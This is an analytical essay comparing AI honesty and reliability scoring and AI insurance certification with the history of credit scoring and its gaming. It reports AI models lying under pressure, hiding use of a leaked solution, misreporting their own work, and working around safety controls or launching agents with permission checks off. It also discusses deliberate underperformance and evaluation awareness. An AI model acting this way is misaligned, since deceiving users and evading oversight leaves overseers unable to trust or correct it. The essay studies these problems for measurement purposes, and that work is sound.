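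A score would be much less useful against correlated loss. If thousands of policyholders use the same model and an update makes it give dangerous advice, they may all claim at once, including those with excellent scores. An insurer can limit this shared exposure by tracking which models its customers depend on, but individual customer scores won't reveal it. Some insurers might therefore keep their exclusions even if a very good score existed.

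CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, partly so that insurers can rely on that verification. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this proposal, funded the paper. Allen also cites the opposite view from the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance.

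Demand is uncertain too. In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But brokers still have to persuade companies to spend the money. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports that Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance broker CRC Specialty, expects a harder conversation about losses and budgets.

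### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

AIUC offers insurance to companies whose agents meet its own standard, AIUC-1. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, published on the website of ElevenLabs, a certified company, the standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, which are more detailed. Half of the controls are mandatory, and the rest apply depending on what the agent does. The controls fall into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The reliability requirements cover hallucinations, meaning invented facts presented as true, and unsafe use of connected software. One mandatory control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires outside experts to test text and voice agents for hallucinations at least every three months.

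Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC and the company first agree which agents to assess and look for missing safeguards, which the company then adds. AIUC tests the live system against thousands of simulated problems modelled on real incidents, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter and a full audit at renewal.

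AIUC gives an example of a control in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Suppose an agent might issue refunds without permission. The company restricts it to approved payment tools, caps the size or rate of transactions and logs every use. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, and the report records what went wrong, how the company fixed it and what risk remains. AIUC argues that testing the underlying model alone could not show whether these restrictions work. It also leaves the final decision to the financial institution, much as each lender chooses its own cutoff for credit scores.

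The company gets a detailed report with its agent's pass and fail rates in each test category, plus a certificate and a badge for its marketing. A customer who sees only the badge knows that the agent passed but can't rank it against other certified agents. The customer should also check which agent the certificate covers. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which system to submit. The company also chooses its auditor from those accredited by AIUC, which writes the standard, runs the tests and sells the insurance.

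ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for tasks such as customer support, became a named AIUC policyholder in February 2026. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says businesses can now insure against risks such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information. Companies that build on its platform start with up to 75% of the certification requirements already met. Limebear says one of them, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, certified its agent in four weeks with less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests.

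This is the clearest case so far of insurance depending on an AI trustworthiness assessment, since the certificate is a condition of cover. The announcement doesn't include the premium or the share of tests that the agents passed. Customers can also learn more from the tests about security and accuracy than about honesty. For example, a hallucination test can show that an agent gave the wrong opening hours, but not whether it internally represented the correct hours.

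### Has a score changed a premium?

An insurance premium depends on how often losses occur and how much they cost, and a pass rate on adversarial tests measures neither. Suppose one agent fails 1% of simulated attacks and another fails 2%, and these rates hold for real attacks. If the first agent faces 10,000 attacks a year and the second faces 1,000, the better-scoring agent will fail 100 times and the other 20. The insurer would also need to know whether a typical failure leads to a lawsuit or only an apology.

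Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* describes how the company, which sells AI cover of up to $25 million per customer, uses measurements of performance and governance to set coverage terms and prices. This is an insurer's account of its own product, and it doesn't show how much a better result saves a customer. CSIS says a state insurance commissioner could encourage lower premiums for certified systems, which suggests that such discounts are not yet normal practice. There is stronger public evidence that a certificate can help a company get cover than that it lowers the premium.

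Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered aiSure policies since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target accuracy or error rate for one use of AI, and pays if the system misses the target. For example, a lender might insure a document-checking system against an error rate above 2%. Both sides have a reason to define errors precisely, and the insurer learns how the system performed. But the target applies to one system and one task, so it wouldn't help another insurer judge a different customer.

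### A number for governance

As described, the AIQ Score looks the most like a credit score. AIQA Global launched it in April 2026 and bases it on 250 data points, 50 for each of five topics: how well AI fits the organisation's strategy, who oversees it and answers for it, how robust the technology is, whether its use is responsible and follows the rules, and how well the organisation adapts and trains its staff. *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) reports that the scale runs from 0 to 200 with a mean of 100. AIQA's chairman, James Malackowski, makes the comparison with credit ratings himself, saying, "Every major asset class eventually gets a quality rating."

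The score rates organisations, not AI models. Two law firms could use the same AI research assistant, which invents the same share of citations at both, and get different scores because one trains its lawyers better and keeps better records. That difference may be useful to know, since trained lawyers are more likely to catch invented citations, but a client would be wrong to read the higher score as a rating of the assistant. Vedder, the first law firm to sign up, wanted to show clients that it governs its use of AI well, which is closer to what the score covers.

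A lender can connect a credit score of 620 to a rate of default, even if that rate changes over time. Shashoua describes no event, such as a lawsuit or an AI failure, whose probability an AIQ Score of 120 would express. If the mean stays at 100, an average company will score 100 whether companies in general govern AI well or badly. AIQA promises more openness than FICO offers about its formula, with transparent criteria and past ratings that anyone could reproduce, but a reproducible score can still fail to predict anything.

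AIQA eventually wants to produce "shadow" ratings of all publicly traded companies from their public disclosures. Lewis Tappan's agency also reported on storekeepers who had not asked to be evaluated, but it used local lawyers who could observe the storekeepers' behavior. A rating based on disclosures would depend mostly on what companies choose to write about themselves.

### Which stage of credit scoring is this?

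The AIQ Score is closest to the points Spiegel awarded to mail-order customers in the 1930s. The designers of both chose factors they had reason to think were important, without first estimating from past outcomes how much each one mattered. AIQA at least starts from published standards, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risk. Munich Re's policies are more like the scorecards Fair Isaac built for individual lenders from the 1950s, because each policy depends on careful measurement for a single customer.

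AIUC-1 applies one standard to many vendors, as the general-purpose credit score did to borrowers, and AIUC has its own money at risk when a certified agent fails. But Fair Isaac could sell a general score only after credit bureaus had collected payment records from thousands of lenders. AIUC sensibly models its tests on known incidents, but those incidents don't show how often agents with a given test result fail. In that respect, AI scoring as a whole is still at the stage credit scoring was at before David Durand compared good and bad loans in 1941.

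Insurers won't necessarily adopt strict requirements just because they are exposed to losses. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff of cyber insurance, which took about two decades to mature. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover but continued to set shallow security requirements and enforce them inconsistently. An AI insurer that demands a strict certificate could likewise lose customers to one that only asks a few questions on a form.

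AIUC could run a study like Durand's, since it will have both test results and claims for the agents it insures. It would need many more claims than a new insurer is likely to have. Like Durand, who sampled only accepted borrowers, AIUC will see claims only from agents that passed, so it won't learn how many of the agents that failed would have been safe to insure.

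## Can honesty and reliability be measured as well as repayment?

Repayment is an unusually convenient thing to predict. Five features of consumer lending help:

- The outcome is clear. A payment arrives by its due date or it doesn't.
- Defaults are common enough to study. If 3% of loans default, 50,000 loans supply the 1,500 bad ones that model builders traditionally want.
- Lenders notice a missed payment quickly and have no reason to hide it, since the fault is the borrower's.
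- There are millions of borrowers, and most of them repay or default for reasons of their own.
- Borrowers' habits change slowly, so last year's record is a good guide to next year.

AI systems fall short of borrowers on all five. The gap is fairly small for everyday reliability but much larger for honesty and for rare, serious failures.

### Is there a clear outcome?

A rater must define failure before counting failures, and researchers disagree about what trustworthiness means. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it.

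Many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, have a similar problem. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, which means that a test measures what it claims to measure. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and only 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

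One example in the review is a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. The review covers papers up to 2024, and practice may have improved since then. A lender can use a scorecard without a good theory of why it works, because later defaults will show whether it does. The buyer of an AI system rarely has such a check and so depends much more on how the benchmark defines what it measures.

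### How MASK tests honesty

The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, tries to give honesty a clear outcome. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer. Sometimes the model's instructions supply the fact, but often it is public knowledge, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Suppose the example asks the model to write a press statement for a politician who boasts of having cut poverty below 5%. The test then works as follows:

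1. The researchers give the model this request, called the pressure prompt, and keep its answer.
2. They ask the model directly, without any pressure, whether the rate was above 5%. They repeat the question three times to see whether the answer is stable.
3. For yes-or-no facts like this one, they also ask two related questions, for example whether more than one American in twenty was poor that year. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no clear belief.
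4. Another language model reads the answers and notes which version of the fact each one asserts. A program compares the press statement with the belief and counts a lie if they differ.

Unlike a payment record, the fourth step requires judgement. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

In early 2025, ten leading models lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. By October 2026, the top scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, were about 96%, with four models statistically tied for first place. MASK can still identify a poor model, but it is now much less useful for ranking the best ones.

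A high score is also less impressive than it sounds, because Scale Labs reports the share of examples on which a model did not lie, including those where it evaded the question or had no clear belief. Such cases make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses, and a model that dodged every question would score 100%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) instead defines its honesty score as the share of honest responses. A model that is honest in 50% of cases, evasive in 30% and dishonest in 20% would score 80% by Scale Labs' method and 50% by the report's. A buyer who received these two scores from different vendors could easily conclude that one model was more honest than the other.

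### Do honesty tests agree with each other?

Different tests of honesty can give opposite results for the same model update. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, reports that the model scored lower on MASK, an honesty test, than the company's other models since Claude Mythos Preview. It more often wrote false claims when instructed to, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning identified the claims as false but described them as doing little harm.

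The same document describes an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, in which Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than its predecessors and less likely to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't. In another test, Anthropic left the solution to a coding problem where the model could find it. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user. MASK would not count this omission as a lie because it tests only for false statements.

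All three results may be correct. A publisher worried about disinformation would care most about the MASK score, while a software company would care more about false reports of finished work, so an average of the three would suit neither.

A model can score well on one honesty test and badly on another. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1% on MASK. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in an Anthropic test, the same model's summaries of its own coding work were dishonest 65.2% of the time, against 4.6% for the later Claude Fable 5. The coding test may have been designed to elicit dishonesty, so customers would not necessarily see a rate of 65%. Even so, a software company that relied on the MASK score would have greatly overestimated Sonnet 4.6's honesty.

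When credit scores disagree, lenders can check which one best predicted defaults. Little comparable work exists for honesty scores. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' scores on MASK, an honesty benchmark, with how often they won a social game as the secret impostor, and found no statistically significant relationship. With only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a real one. Winning the game also depends on skill at deception, which a model could have without using it on customers.

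Testers can't catch some dishonesty by checking statements against known facts. Suppose a model objects to a certain kind of work, completes 40% of the tasks when it could complete 60%, and presents the result as its best effort. Anyone who saw only those results would conclude that the tasks were hard. To expose the shortfall, a tester would have to compare the model's results on matched tasks that differed only in their stated purpose.

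A missed payment counts against a borrower whether they could not pay or chose not to. For an AI system, the distinction between inability and choice matters, because honesty depends on what the system represents internally. Raters also have to allow for models that recognise when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) regards this as a reason to doubt favourable results.

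### Reliability has a clearer outcome

Reliability is more like repayment than honesty is, because a rater can check whether a system did its task without having to determine what it believed. Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents on general research tasks and on simulated customer service tasks, such as handling refunds and changing bookings. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made the agents' software tools fail 20% of the time.

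The agents handled broken tools well but reworded instructions less well, though an engineer might expect the opposite. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The agents' confidence matched their results better on those 26 tasks than on all 50. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Credit files contain errors too, but a scorecard built from hundreds of thousands of records can tolerate more of them than a benchmark with 50 tasks.

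Rabanser and colleagues also left safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would have an excellent average. This problem matters little in credit scoring because a lender can't lose much more than the balance of the loan, but an agent with access to a company's database can cause damage far greater than its fee.

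A more recent paper, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), tested 18 models on simple questions. The five best answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. The paper also estimated how often a model would be right 16 times in a row, with four tries at each of four variants of a question. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and the worst of the 18 reached 18.6%.

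Small differences on a single try became large ones on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the first and 29.4 on the second. A buyer who wants an assistant to suggest ideas can use the single-try score, but one who wants to automate thousands of payments needs something more like the stricter measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If the tries had been independent, it would have succeeded 16 times in a row only 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did much better because its errors recurred on the same few prompts. A buyer would benefit from avoiding those prompts but could not easily identify them in advance, because a model that failed one variant of a prompt usually passed the other three.

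These figures exaggerate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. People also make mistakes on them. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

### How many successful tests are enough?

Rare failures are hard to measure however clearly the rater defines them. Suppose an AI agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a single failure. To find the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, we look for the rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

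(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) = 0.001, or about 0.1%

If an agent passes every test, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a rough upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. An agent that passes 3,000 tests could therefore still fail once in every 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times a year if it handles a million requests. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the rater would need about three million tests without a failure.

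The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. *Humanity's First Exam* includes 3,264 runs per model, but these are six repeats of 544 prompts. If a model always gave the same result on the same prompt, the repeats would add no information, and a perfect score would show only that the failure rate was below 3/544, or 0.55%. The four variants of each question are also similar to one another, so the true limit could be higher.

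Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could establish such a low rate by testing alone, since it would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Aviation engineers also analyse how failures could arise. This analysis is much harder for a language model, because researchers only partly understand its inner workings.

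Monitoring AI systems in use provides far more trials than laboratory testing can. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases where the model worked around safety controls or launched other agents with permission checks switched off. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even at a rate of exactly 0.01%, a laboratory that ran 3,000 independent tests would have a 74% chance of seeing no cases.

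A rater would need 50,000 loans to collect 1,500 defaults at a 3% default rate, but 15 million recorded uses of an AI system to collect 1,500 failures that happen once in 10,000 uses. Widely used AI systems could supply that many. Getting someone to notice and report the failures is the greater obstacle. A lender knows when a payment is late, but a customer who gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong. The company best placed to detect the error is often the vendor, and reporting it would lower the vendor's own score.

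### Many policies, few models

Credit models learn from large numbers of borrowers. The Federal Reserve Board's staff had records on about 300,000 people and estimated weights for 19 attributes. Ren and colleagues tested 30 AI models, and the two reliability studies above covered 15 and 18. Thirty models are far too few to estimate that many weights. A rater could get a bigger sample by scoring the products that companies build on these models, but many of those products share a model and can fail together.

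An insurer can see the problem in a simple example. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies to companies that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of making a claim in a given year. It expects 100 claims. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is:

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 9.95

In about 95% of years there will be between 80 and 120 claims. If each claim costs $50,000, the insurer expects to pay $5 million and can be fairly confident of paying no more than about $6 million.

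Now suppose that all the agents use the same model, and the only danger is a fault in it that triggers every policy at once. The fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The insurer still expects 100 claims on average, but it will receive either none or 10,000. The standard deviation is now:

10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 995

In the bad year it owes $500 million. But each customer's risk is exactly 1% in both cases, so a perfectly calibrated score would be the same for all of them, and the insurer could not detect the danger from it. The insurer's own claims history might not reveal the danger either, because it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

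Real portfolios lie between these extremes. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two policies raises the standard deviation to about 100, ten times the figure for independent policies. Borrowers' defaults are also correlated, since recessions make many borrowers default together. But most borrowers keep paying during a recession, while a faulty update can reach every user of a model on the same day.

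Buying from several vendors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models from different companies tended to fail on the same prompts. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined. The researchers picked prompts that were hard for models, so failures may overlap less in normal business. An insurer would still be unwise to treat two vendors' models as unrelated risks.

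### What happens to a score after an update?

A credit score remains useful for months because the borrower changes little in that time, but an AI model with nearly the same name as its predecessor may be a different system. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, the older version scored 49.7% and the newer one 73.7%, so a buyer who used the old score would have seriously underrated the new model. Updates can also make a result worse, as the fall in Mythos 5.1's MASK score shows.

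The Federal Reserve Board's staff followed borrowers for 18 months to see who would default. With a new release every ten weeks, a rater who waited that long would end up scoring a model about seven versions old. Even quarterly testing, which the AIUC-1 standard requires, could miss a version. *Humanity's First Exam* could not evaluate Gemini 3.5 Flash on its final set of questions because Google had withdrawn the model and sent its users to a newer one.

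A score may not describe a single system, even at one point in time. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when safety filters flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Testers had to search separate logs to learn which model they had scored. Scores also depend on settings. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the strict measure at its highest reasoning effort and 35.3% at low effort. A customer who chose the cheaper setting would get a much less reliable product than the published result suggested.

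The EU's AI Act already requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, meaning one used for sensitive purposes such as medical triage. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines a hospital triage system that the vendor retrains every night for a month during an outbreak, while also adding fairness rules and a new way of explaining decisions. Accuracy stays stable and the vendor insists that nothing important has changed, but many doctors disagree.

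Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same only if it keeps its function, its requirements for working properly, and the degree to which it meets them. By this definition, the hospital probably has a new system. The definition helps in deciding what a certificate should record, but a rater usually still has to test an updated system to learn whether it meets the requirements as well as before.

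For this reason, an AI score should be issued for a specific version and settings, and expire when either changes materially. If a vendor's last five updates barely affected reliability, a buyer can reasonably expect the same of the sixth. But the 3,000 successful tests in the earlier calculation set a limit on the failure rate of the version tested, and applying that limit to the next version means assuming that the update didn't make failures more common.

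### Scoring systems on what they do in use

The best reply to these difficulties is that raters should rely less on laboratory tests and more on deployed systems' logged incidents and insurance claims. Credit reporting moved from judging character to recording payments. An AI rater could likewise stop trying to measure honesty directly and instead count wrongly issued refunds, deleted files and successful claims. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend incident reports and investigations like those in safety-critical industries.

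Such a log would need a shared definition of an incident, and it would have to record the version of the system involved and the total number of uses. The total matters because ten incidents would be alarming in 1,000 uses but reassuring in ten million. Someone other than the vendor would have to check the entries.

If companies agreed to share their logs, raters could measure everyday reliability almost as well as lenders measure repayment. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same assistant and each logs 10,000 conversations a year. Together they would log about 1.9 million in ten weeks. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 190 times, which is enough to estimate its rate well and compare it with the previous version's. A failure that occurs once in a million would appear about twice. Raters still could not measure the risk of rare disasters or of faults that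 no one has yet triggered.

New systems, like borrowers with thin files, would have little history to score. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading the evidence about a system instead of the system itself. Its performance scale has four levels. At level 1 nobody knows how well the system performs, at level 2 someone has tested it on a similar task, and at level 3 someone has tested it systematically on the buyer's own task and estimated the uncertainty. Level 4 also requires measuring how well people do their work with it. A high grade means the buyer can know what to expect, even if the performance is mediocre.

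Incident logs are weakest as a measure of honesty. A customer who believes a false statement has no reason to complain, so a system that deceived people skilfully could build up a clean record. Reviewers could check a random sample of conversations for unreported false statements. This would reveal inaccurate answers, but reviewers would still need a test like MASK to tell whether the system had represented those answers internally as false.

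## How were credit scores gamed, and did reliance weaken them?

Model builders fit a scorecard to the records of people who mostly didn't know which facts would count. Once borrowers know, some of them change those facts. Suppose a woman owes $4,500 on a credit card with a $5,000 limit. If she spends less and pays the debt down to $1,000, her score is likely to rise, and she is also a safer borrower because she owes less. If she instead opens a second card with the same limit and moves half the debt to it, she uses 45% of her total limit rather than 90%. Her score may rise, but she owes as much as before. This second change is gaming, because it raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

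Lenders also checked less of everything else once they had scores. There is better evidence of damage from this than from anything borrowers did.

### Renting a good record

An authorised user is someone who may use another person's credit card but has no legal duty to pay the bill. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how a rule written to help married women made it possible to game credit scores through these accounts. In the 1970s, women complained that they could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts in the husband's name alone. Since 1975, Regulation B has required lenders to report accounts on which a spouse is an authorised user, and to consider them when that spouse applies for credit. Lenders generally reported every authorised user without marking which were spouses. Fair Isaac could not tell spouses from strangers, so the FICO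 score traditionally gave all such accounts the same weight as a person's own.

The account's whole history also appeared on the user's record, no matter when the cardholder had added them, so a 20-year-old could acquire 15 years of on-time payments.

In 2007 companies began to sell this advantage. For a fee, a company found a cardholder with a good record who would add the customer to an account in return for a share of the money. The customer received neither a card nor the account number, so could not spend anything. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reports that being added to a better account could raise a score by as many as 400 points under older versions of the formula, almost three-quarters of the range.

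Avery and colleagues estimated more typical gains. They added a simulated card to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003. The card was 16 years old and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Its age and limit came from the 90th percentile of real accounts, so the results are close to the most a customer could expect. They measured the gains on the Federal Reserve staff's own score, which gives a person's percentile in the population and is not comparable with FICO points.

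The average person rose by 6.9 percentiles. People with no more than two accounts of their own rose from 44.6 to 64.0, and people whose oldest account was less than two years old rose from 37.9 to 60.3. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, whose scores are too low for ordinary loan terms, moved up into the next category, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent delinquencies did. A rented account therefore does much more to make up for a limited credit history than to hide missed payments.

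These figures show the effect renting could have, not how often people did it. Credit records don't show who paid for a place on an account. The rating agency Fitch found authorised-user accounts on the records of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on mortgages, and took them as a sign of poor underwriting. But 35% of people in the Federal Reserve sample had at least one such account, so many defaulters would have had one anyway. Fitch's observation would be more informative with a count of the same accounts among borrowers who repaid.

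### Fair Isaac changes its mind

In June 2007 Fair Isaac announced that FICO 08, the next version of its credit score, would ignore authorised-user accounts. Large lenders had asked for the change. Inman (2007) reported that some critics were already arguing that the score had become too easy to manipulate and so less useful for predicting repayment. A former Fair Isaac manager told American Banker that card issuers had only themselves to blame, because they could have asked authorised users how they were related to the cardholder.

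Without that information, Fair Isaac could not exclude strangers without also excluding spouses and children. Some lenders then told the company that equal-credit law required them to count a spouse's accounts, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08*. On 31 July 2008, Fair Isaac restored the accounts. It said it had found a way to limit the effect of tampering while preserving the benefit for spouses and other genuine users, whom it estimated at more than 50 million (Fair Isaac, 2008). The announcement did not explain how the formula distinguished genuine users from strangers. According to Avery and colleagues, the accounts ended up with less weight.

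Dropping authorised-user accounts would have made scores slightly less accurate. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts, its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic fell from 57.1 to 57.0. This statistic is the largest gap, across all cutoff scores, between the percentage of bad borrowers and the percentage of good borrowers who score below the cutoff. The loss was generally larger for people with thin files or short histories, who also gain the most from renting a place on someone else's account. The data that were easiest to manipulate were therefore most informative about the people who had reason to manipulate them. However, the records predate the rental business, so the comparison shows how much genuine accounts improve accuracy, not how much harm rented ones did.

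A new version of a score protects only the lenders who switch to it, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stayed with the older model. The credit bureau Experian still tells consumers, in *What Is an Authorized User on a Credit Card?*, that becoming an authorised user can improve their score.

Renting accounts was one form of credit repair, the business of raising people's scores for a fee. Not all credit repair is gaming. A company can raise a customer's score by persuading a bureau to correct an error, which makes the score more accurate, or to delete a record of a real late payment, which makes it less accurate.

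### The cutoff at 620

A loan officer can learn things that never enter a credit score, for example that an applicant's employer is about to close. Economists call this soft information, because the lender can't easily document it for anyone else. Collecting it takes time, and a lender that plans to sell the loan has less reason to spend that time, since investors pay only for what they can see, such as the score.

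*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) looked for this effect in subprime mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had urged caution with scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted the same number as a rule of thumb, which made loans just above it easier to securitise (bundle into securities and sell). Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so if loans to the second group do noticeably worse, lenders probably treated the two groups differently. Using a method called regression discontinuity design, the researchers fitted one curve to loan results below 620 and another to those above, then measured the gap between the curves at 620.

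The sample contained more than a million securitised home loans from 2001 to 2006. The striking results came from low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income. About 110% more of these loans had credit scores just above 620 than just below. The loans just above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted 10 to 25% more often within two years. This added between half a percentage point and one point to an average default rate of about 5%.

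Loans with full documentation had a similar cutoff at 600. Twice as many loans were just above it as just below, yet the researchers found no significant difference in defaults. This fits their explanation, because a loan officer has less to find out by other means when borrowers have proved their income and assets.

Borrowers could have produced the same pattern if risky applicants had raised their scores to just above 620. Keys and colleagues thought this unlikely, since raising a score usually takes three to six months and hitting a particular number is hard. Strict laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey also gave them a natural experiment, because investors became reluctant to buy loans from those states. The gap at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned soon after the states relaxed them, which left borrowers little time to adjust their scores.

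If this account is correct, loans to borrowers with a score of 620 got worse because lenders stopped checking other things. Those checks were part of the reason the score had predicted well. No borrower had tampered with the score, so this wasn't gaming in the strict sense.

### Did securitisation cause the jump?

Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* accepts that lenders checked borrowers less carefully above 620 but rejects the reason given for it. The paper points out that a sample made up entirely of securitised loans can't show whether loans above the cutoff were more likely to be sold. Its own data included loans that lenders had kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%, while the share of loans sold fell by an estimated 0.6 points. The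 pattern was the same at 660, where defaults jumped by 2.1 points and the share sold fell by 0.2 points.

They trace the cutoffs at 620 and 660 to instructions for lenders. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of borrowers above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. The mortgage companies' software applied the same cutoffs, so an applicant at 619 was more likely to go to a human underwriter than one at 620.

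Bubb and Kaufman also show that such a rule can make sense even for a lender that keeps all its loans. Suppose a detailed review costs $500 and catches half of the applicants who would default, each of whom would cost the lender $10,000. The review saves an average of $5,000 times the applicant's default risk, so it is worth doing only if that risk is above 10%.

If 100 applicants each have an 11% risk of default, the lender reviews them and turns away, on average, 5.5 of the 11 future defaulters. It makes 94.5 loans, of which 5.8% default. It doesn't review applicants with a 9% risk, so 9% of their loans default. The safer group's loans therefore default more often, even though the lender hasn't been careless.

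Bubb and Kaufman also dispute the other evidence. They argue that studying low-documentation loans biases the result, because deciding how much proof to demand is part of checking a borrower. They add that the Georgia and New Jersey laws aimed to reduce defaults directly, and they found no effect of those laws on the share of loans sold. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, replied with data on both sold and retained loans. They maintained that securitisation did weaken screening of subprime borrowers with low documentation, partly because it changed how long lenders had to wait to sell a loan.

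Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case for the mortgage market as a whole, since they could measure the share of loans sold and it didn't jump at the cutoff. The narrower claim about subprime loans with low documentation is harder to dismiss. On either account, lenders looked less closely at people who had passed the cutoff, and more of those people defaulted.

### Default models that stopped working

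The dispute over 620 concerns one point on the scale. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied the whole subprime market as lenders sold more of their loans. In 1997, the borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, because lenders now relied much more on the numbers that investors could see when setting rates.

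The researchers then built a model to predict defaults, using loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans. They applied it to loans made later, when lenders securitised about 70%. The model predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did.

Suppose two applicants have the same score of 640 and the same down payment, but one is about to lose his job. In 1998 a loan officer talks to both and rejects the one whose job is at risk. Only the other applicant enters the repayment data, so the data show that borrowers with that score and down payment usually repay. In 2005 nobody asks about the job, both applicants get loans, and the model still predicts the old default rate. The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this criticism in 1976, arguing that past statistical relationships can stop holding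 when people's incentives change.

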